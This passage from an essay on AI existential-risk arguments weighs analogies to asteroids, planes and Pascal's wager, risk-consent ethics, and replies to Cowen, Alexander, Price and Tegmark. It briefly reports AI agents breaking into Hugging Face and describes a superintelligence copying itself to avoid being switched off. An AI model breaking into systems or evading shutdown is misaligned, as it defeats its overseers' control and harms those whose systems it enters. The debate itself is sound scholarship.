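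Asteroid defense thus falls short of Jones's benchmark even though no company makes money from the threat. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI. If rich countries restrict development, others may speed up their own to capture the profits, increasing the danger the restrictions were meant to reduce. With asteroids, no country can gain an advantage by making an impact more likely.

Countries have also cooperated to some extent on asteroid defense. The European spacecraft Hera, launched in 2024, will inspect the asteroid that DART struck, and American scientists are taking part in the mission. But sharing research is easier than sharing a large sacrifice, which the spending Jones recommends would require.

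### When people could aim the asteroid

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that asteroid deflection could create a threat, because a country that can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push a harmless one toward it. Sagan and Ostro calculated that nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons could put one asteroid, 1991 OA, on a collision course in 2070. With a nearly complete catalog of large asteroids, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one, redirect it and cause an impact.

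Sagan and Ostro put the natural risk of an impact that disrupts civilization at about one in a few thousand per century, which is small compared with many other risks. Suppose it is one in 5,000. Deflection technology that removed this risk completely would still make people less safe if its misuse were more likely than that to cause a comparable disaster in a century. They thought the risk of misuse was probably much higher, and pointed to Hitler's order in 1945 to destroy what Germans would need to survive.

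Sagan and Ostro advised searching for asteroids first and developing deflection later. Six telescopes could find more than 95 percent of the large asteroids within 30 years for $300 million. Astronomers would usually have decades of warning, so waiting to develop deflection would reduce safety very little. Comets from the outer solar system were an exception because astronomers might detect them only a few months before impact, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defense against them was unaffordable and would create even less acceptable dangers.

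Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the threat has been overstated. Steering an asteroid into Earth takes more accuracy than making one miss, and the target would have months or years to push it away again. The impact would also devastate the attacker's friends, and anyone able to move an asteroid could make cheaper weapons. These are good reasons to think a government seeking military advantage would choose something else. They are less reassuring about someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, though such a person would probably find biological weapons easier to obtain.

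Once people can steer asteroids, the danger depends partly on what they choose to do, which makes the asteroid case more like AI. Some AI safety research has the same problem. A method that makes an AI system reliably follow its developer's instructions would reduce the chance of losing control of it, but would also make it more useful to a developer with bad intentions.

### Consent to a risk that others create

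Passengers accept the risk of a flight when they board, but residents beneath the flight path have not agreed to it. One response is to require people's consent before exposing them to a risk. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that a rule of actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. One person who objected to the risk from traffic could then have the roads closed.

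*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep such a right without forbidding ordinary life. Either imposing a risk violates the right only above some threshold, or strong enough reasons can override the right. A threshold would be easy to apply to the plane's 10 percent risk, which is far above anything people tolerate from strangers, but at one in a million, the argument would return to whose estimate to believe.

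*The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) describes a dilemma. A strict right against risk seems to forbid almost everything, but permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms ignores who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. The cost-loss rule has the second problem when one person bears a risk for another's gain. It would let two developers expose a bystander to a 5 percent chance of death if they earned enough.

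In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) takes a position between these. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test because people who endanger each other on the roads also benefit from using them. Whether AI passes depends on what each exposed person stands to gain. An old or ill person might gain decades of life if Bostrom's hopes are right, but a healthy young person whose only gain is slightly cheaper goods would be accepting a serious danger for very little.

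Even a person who expects to gain may object to having no say. The interviewee in The World complains that someone in San Francisco could decide that his two-year-old son will merge with machines, and calls this a radical thing to force on people undemocratically. An elected legislature could give the public a say without giving every citizen a veto, though it would represent only one country's citizens.

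People who impose risks often justify them partly by promising compensation, an idea that *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines. Nobody could pay compensation after extinction, so AI developers would have to pay it in advance. At $10 million per life, compensating Americans alone for a 10 percent risk of extinction would cost $340 trillion, about eleven times the country's annual output. For a 0.1 percent risk, it would cost $3.4 trillion.

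In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018), Hayenhjelm considers the stricter principle that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could repair even in principle. This would rule out risking extinction. But an ordinary death is also irreparable, so without some limit on scale or probability, the principle would forbid driving too.

Consent also requires people to trust what the experts tell them. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that for a non-expert, much of the danger may be that the experts are wrong. If a developer puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and a member of the public sees a 5 percent chance that it is really 10 percent, that person faces an average risk of about 0.6 percent, most of it from the developer's possible error. The developer might think the risk acceptable, and the other person might reasonably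 refuse it.

A pause also affects people without their consent, including patients who might die before AI leads to a cure. But a right not to be exposed to risk does not obviously include a right to have others endanger everyone to develop a cure. A patient may accept a 10 percent chance of dying in surgery, but that does not entitle them to impose the same risk on everyone else in the hospital. Bostrom could reply that everyone in the hospital has the same disease, since everyone ages, though they may still disagree about whether to operate.

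## Whether the critics answer the claim being made

When Bostrom compares AI to heart surgery, he disputes the assumption that staying behind is safe, which the plane analogy depends on. A critic who says that AI is not a vehicle doesn't answer the analogy, because nobody who uses it thinks AI is a vehicle. Most objections are harder to classify than these two.

### A test in three steps

1. Restate the analogy as a conditional: if the risk is this high, and a precaution would reduce it by this much at this cost, then someone should take the precaution.
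2. Find the premise that the objection denies.
3. Suppose the objection is true, and ask whether the verdict changes.

Tegmark's asteroid analogy can be restated as the claim that people should launch a mission if half of all experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction and the mission could prevent it at a bearable cost. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) points out that AI, unlike a tsunami, is not a natural disaster over which people have little control. This difference strengthens the case for acting, because if companies were towing the asteroid toward Earth, the obvious response would be to tell them to stop. Goudarzi likewise suggests that if AI is causing existential worry, it may be time to "put the brakes on".

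The blog post *AI risks* (2023) disputes the probability. It separates things that can hurt people without anyone's help, such as fire, smallpox, hippos and asteroids, from things that do so only when people use them badly, such as knives, opiates and grand pianos. The author puts AI in the second group because computers have become far better at chess, drawing and conversation without ever resisting being switched off. If that is right, the risk of losing control is smaller, and an expensive precaution may not be justified. But planes belong in the second group too, since they mostly crash when people build, maintain or fly them badly, and a passenger would still refuse to board one with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The author's evidence is also weaker now than it was in March 2023, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

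Critics seldom dispute the recommended response in the source case, because writers choose cases in which it is easy to accept. Hanson comes close to disputing it when he says that people who receive a vague warning of a future "thing" should usually wait until they know more.

The investor Marc Andreessen answers a different claim in *AI Will Save the World* (2023). He says that AI is not killer software that will "spring to life" and decide to murder people, as in films. Passengers want to know how likely a plane is to crash even though planes don't decide to crash. But Andreessen also says that people own and control AI. If he means that developers cannot lose control of it, he is disputing the probability of disaster and needs evidence for that. The subtitle of Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) notes that imagining something terrible does not mean it will happen.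 The plane analogy does not assume that it will, since at a 10 percent risk the plane lands safely nine times out of ten.

| Kind of objection | Example | If the objection is true |
|---|---|---|
| Denies an input | *AI risks*: AI is a tool, dangerous only when people use it badly | The probability falls, and expensive precautions may not be worthwhile |
| Rejects the verdict in the source case | Hanson: after a vague warning, wait for details | The analogy gives no reason to start now |
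| Names a difference that matters | Bostrom: the people who stay behind are already dying | Refusing may cost more lives than it saves |
| Answers another claim | Andreessen: AI will not spring to life and decide to kill | The verdict stays the same |

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) makes several of these objections in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argues that Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, in which their country dominated much of the world and no technology changed life radically, and he expects AI to end it. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw such effects, and he thinks nobody can foresee the medium- or long-term effects of AI either.

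Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He calls extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a working society, so people who argue about the future at length become more and more pessimistic.

The essay reprints a post from his blog, Marginal Revolution. Upcarta's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) gives the post's original title and its date, 27 March. Scott Alexander replied within three days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that there was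 nothing to worry about.

Alexander says he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and tries three. Cowen might mean that things rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI won't. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which past cases one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but in each of about a dozen cases where a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestor, the ancestor died out. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (past occurrences + 1) / (past cases + 2). The estimated chance of extinction is 1/102, or about 1 percent, based on the inventions and 13/14, or about 93 percent, based on the species. Even the lower figure would justify some precaution.

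Cowen might instead mean that there are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium, or they could have died long ago. Alexander objects that the outcomes need not be equally likely or equally specific, and that if we counted them equally, anyone could lower the estimated risk by inventing more. The argument also treats extinction as one detailed future, when it is a whole class of them. If there are 1,000 detailed futures with a 0.1 percent chance each, every one is unlikely, as Cowen says. But if everyone dies in a hundred of them, the chance of extinction is 10 percent.

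On the last reading, people should treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when they also had no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a flaw similar to that of the argument from a hundred outcomes. He says that people who know nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. But AI might kill everyone, greatly improve life, or change little, and these three outcomes cannot each have a 50 percent chance. He doesn't base his estimate of 33 percent on this rule, and says it comes from thinking about the question a lot.

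### If Cowen means that nobody can steer

All three readings treat Cowen as saying that the risk is low, but he also imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain about whether it could land. He answers that the calm is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option, and the remaining choice is whether people get something in return for the disruption. With AI, he expects cheaper intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If Americans wait, he expects China to get ahead, and he sees no chance of international cooperation. Alexander quotes Cowen at length but omits these paragraphs, resuming where Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge".

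The starship story would have to change to fit this argument. Suppose the ship will land whatever anyone does, and the only choice is whether an American or a Chinese delegation meets it. Even with a 33 percent chance that the aliens kill everyone, Americans might sensibly send their delegation. Alexander's reply doesn't address this argument. By the three-step test, Cowen has named a difference that matters, because a passenger can stay on the ground, and Cowen thinks humanity doesn't have that option.

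Alexander still had good reason to read the post as he did. Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility that should not impress readers, which is a claim about probability, not steering. In an interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen*, a post on Stanford's Book Haven blog, he says he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state as a precaution. Alexander mentions in *Open Thread 270* that he and Cowen exchanged further replies, partly about whether he had misunderstood Cowen.

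The argument about steering also has a gap. Even if the calm must end, some ways of ending it may be more dangerous than others. The passenger in the besieged city had nowhere safe to stay, but still did better to wait for the convoy. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if American companies go ahead at full speed. Cowen is right if slowing down would let China take the lead and raise the risk to 12 percent, but if it would lower the risk to 9.9 percent, the reduction is worth about $3.4 trillion at Jones's valuation of American lives. Cowen therefore has to show that the disadvantages of slowing down would outweigh the benefits, which requires a forecast about companies, governments and China.

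That forecast is hard to combine with radical agnosticism. Cowen allows that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, and a forecast about a treaty in the next few years may count as one. But he also believes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which he can't know if nobody can foresee the long-term results of a radical technology.

Cowen accepts some precaution. He supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it. He objects to halting or slowing AI, so the starship analogy would be a better argument against someone who wanted to do nothing.

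### Is this Pascal's wager?

Critics also compare warnings about AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, even if God probably does not exist. In a variant that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $10 today and promises an absurdly large sum tomorrow, such as $1,000 trillion. Someone who thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept would expect to get back $1,000 on average. Most people would still keep their $10, because they distrust reasoning that favors the most extravagant promise.

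One way to tell whether an argument works like this is to cap the stakes. If the most the stranger could pay were $1 million, the offer would be worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. The plane analogy still works with a cap. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death is worth $1 million, even to a passenger who cares about nobody else.

The comparison with Pascal becomes fairer as the probability falls. Removing a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent per person, or about $3.4 million for all Americans. To justify spending much more, we would have to count people not yet born. If extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is an expected loss of 10 million lives, but that figure depends on a probability nobody can check.

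The same problem can arise at a 10 percent risk if one person's action hardly changes it. By the cost-loss rule, a $1,000 donation to AI safety breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 3.4 trillion, counting only American lives. No donor could know whether their donation did that. But if a million people each gave $1,000, they would raise $1 billion, and people can reasonably argue about whether that much research would reduce the risk enough to break even.

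Someone who wears a seat belt on a short drive also acts on a tiny chance, but isn't making Pascal's mistake, because accident records show how much seat belts help across millions of drives. AI safety has no such record, so a donor who can't explain how the research as a whole would make a difference is closer to the person who gives the stranger $10.

### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues for taking AI risk seriously without appealing to infinite stakes. He says that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He accuses the journal *Nature* of forgetting this in a 2023 editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

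Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that a seal could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk of extinction that people should accept.

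The principle follows from the cost-loss rule, because the break-even probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose delaying the shuttle was just worthwhile at a 1 percent risk to seven people. If a delay cost the same but 8 billion lives were at stake, it would be worthwhile at a risk of about one in 114 billion.

Almost any imaginable catastrophe could exceed a threshold that low. Sagan and Ostro estimate the chance of an asteroid disrupting civilization at one in a few thousand per century, far above one in 10 million, and the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics may be higher still. Price's principle implies that each of these dangers deserves consideration, but it does not determine how to divide money among them. Price recognizes that resources are limited and recommends that people working on the short-term and long-term risks of AI cooperate.

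The principle can also count against precaution. If AI could help prevent an engineered pandemic, as Cowen's argument suggests, a long pause might increase the risk of extinction. A one-in-10-million chance of that would be enough for the pause to exceed Price's threshold. He places the burden of proof on people who dismiss AI risk, but this is fair only if caution carries no comparable danger.

Price borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors test many healthy people for heart attacks because missing one is much worse than running a needless test. Courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Which mistake to avoid depends on how bad each one is. Hearing out a warning about AI has little downside, like a test in the emergency room, so Price's criticism of *Nature* is sound. Halting an industry has a much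 larger downside, so supporters of a halt also need evidence that it would work.

### The charge of distraction

The *Nature* editorial also described talk of extinction as a magician's trick that draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Goudarzi quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of information. Tegmark had already compared this kind of objection to refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

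If talking about the asteroid distracted people from other problems, the talk would do some harm, but the asteroid would be just as dangerous. Suppose a campaign about extinction delays action on present harms, and the delay does $50 billion of damage. At Jones's valuation, the campaign breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0015 percentage points, and does net harm if it lowers it by less.

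How much distraction there has been is a question of fact. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look for evidence of four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- more hype and investment;
- technology executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies steering public discussion toward future risks;
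- politicians writing laws about future systems.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. Companies also have to respond to present problems. In February 2024, for example, Google took its Gemini image generator offline because its pictures were historically inaccurate and biased. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes that year and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Erich Grunewald's analysis of Google searches and funding for ethics organizations, which found that interest in AI ethics had stayed steady or grown.

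This is good evidence against a large distraction, but a smaller one could still exist, since attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, people worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which may do little to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

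Bender also says people should respond as in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, where the monster usually turns out to be a person in a mask. If there is no danger, all the attention is wasted, but that is an objection to the estimated probability of danger. A bad motive for a warning does not make it false, but motives matter when an argument relies on someone's word. A reader who trusts the 10 percent figure only because AI executives repeat it has reason to discount it, but less reason to discount the same figure from academics with nothing to sell.

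### Objections that recommend a different precaution

Some people who appear to object to the plane analogy accept its conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one." That is equivalent to staying off the plane. Pinker disagrees with Tegmark mainly about how easy that will be. Swoboda and colleagues doubt it will be easy, because developers may not recognize that a system is dangerous before they build it, and competition encourages them to play down the risk.

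Other critics argue that people could stop the system later. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and could copy itself to other machines first. Schmidt does deny an input, since a reliable off switch would remove much of the danger, as the parachutes would in the plane story. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

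Swoboda and colleagues also discuss an argument from human frailty. On this view, AI endangers humanity only when combined with recklessness, ignorance or malice, so reducing those would make special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. As with the plane, the cause of the danger affects which precaution to take but doesn't change the verdict. If mechanics are careless, better training might help more than a new design. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the worst scenarios to learn which human weaknesses matter most.

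### Tegmark's list of excuses

Advocates can also fail to answer the claim being made. Tegmark sorts responses to AI risk under thirteen headings, nearly all of which are things someone might say about an asteroid. He describes the most influential responses as a mixture of "denial, mockery, and resignation".

The asteroid comparison makes disagreement look like denial because the story begins after astronomers have found the object and estimated the danger. With a real asteroid, a reassuring answer may be correct, as it was for 2024 YR4. *Max Tegmark's new Time article on how we're in a Don't Look*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the comparison because someone like LeCun would find it harder to answer with a comparison to airplane safety. That is partly because an asteroid has no builders who could improve it and no benefits to lose.

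Some of Tegmark's replies are good enough. He tells people who think humanity deserves extinction that they have no right to impose it on everyone else. When Ng compares worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, Tegmark replies that many researchers now expect advanced AI within decades, which addresses Ng's point about timing.

Under "There is no asteroid", he answers people who think only brains can be intelligent. He says intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon. But many skeptics, including LeCun, agree with this and still think the fears of extinction are wrong.

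Tegmark explains some of the disagreement by pointing out that most AI researchers depend on money from large technology companies, though he also mentions more innocent causes, such as the difficulty of imagining exponential change. Bender blames the same industry for exaggerating the danger. Neither explanation shows how large the danger is.

Tegmark answers the argument "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" by saying that superintelligence will bring great benefits only if it is aligned with human goals. This answer is incomplete, because Bostrom and Jones already allow for the chance that it won't be aligned and still find that a large risk can be worth taking if AI would greatly lengthen people's lives. A full reply would have to dispute their assumptions about those benefits, or show that a later launch could bring them at a lower risk.

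Tegmark discusses the worry about China under the heading "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". He doubts that a six-month pause would change who wins the race. That is a reasonable defense of a pause that short, but a country that stopped for ten years could fall far behind. Calling the competition a suicide race would not persuade a government that expects to control its own AI and fears what a rival would do with the technology.

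Tegmark's last heading is "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it", and he answers that not trying is the surest way to fail. This answers someone who has given up, but Cowen objects that trying could leave the danger in place while losing the benefits and the American lead. To answer him, Tegmark would need evidence that enough countries and companies would slow down together.
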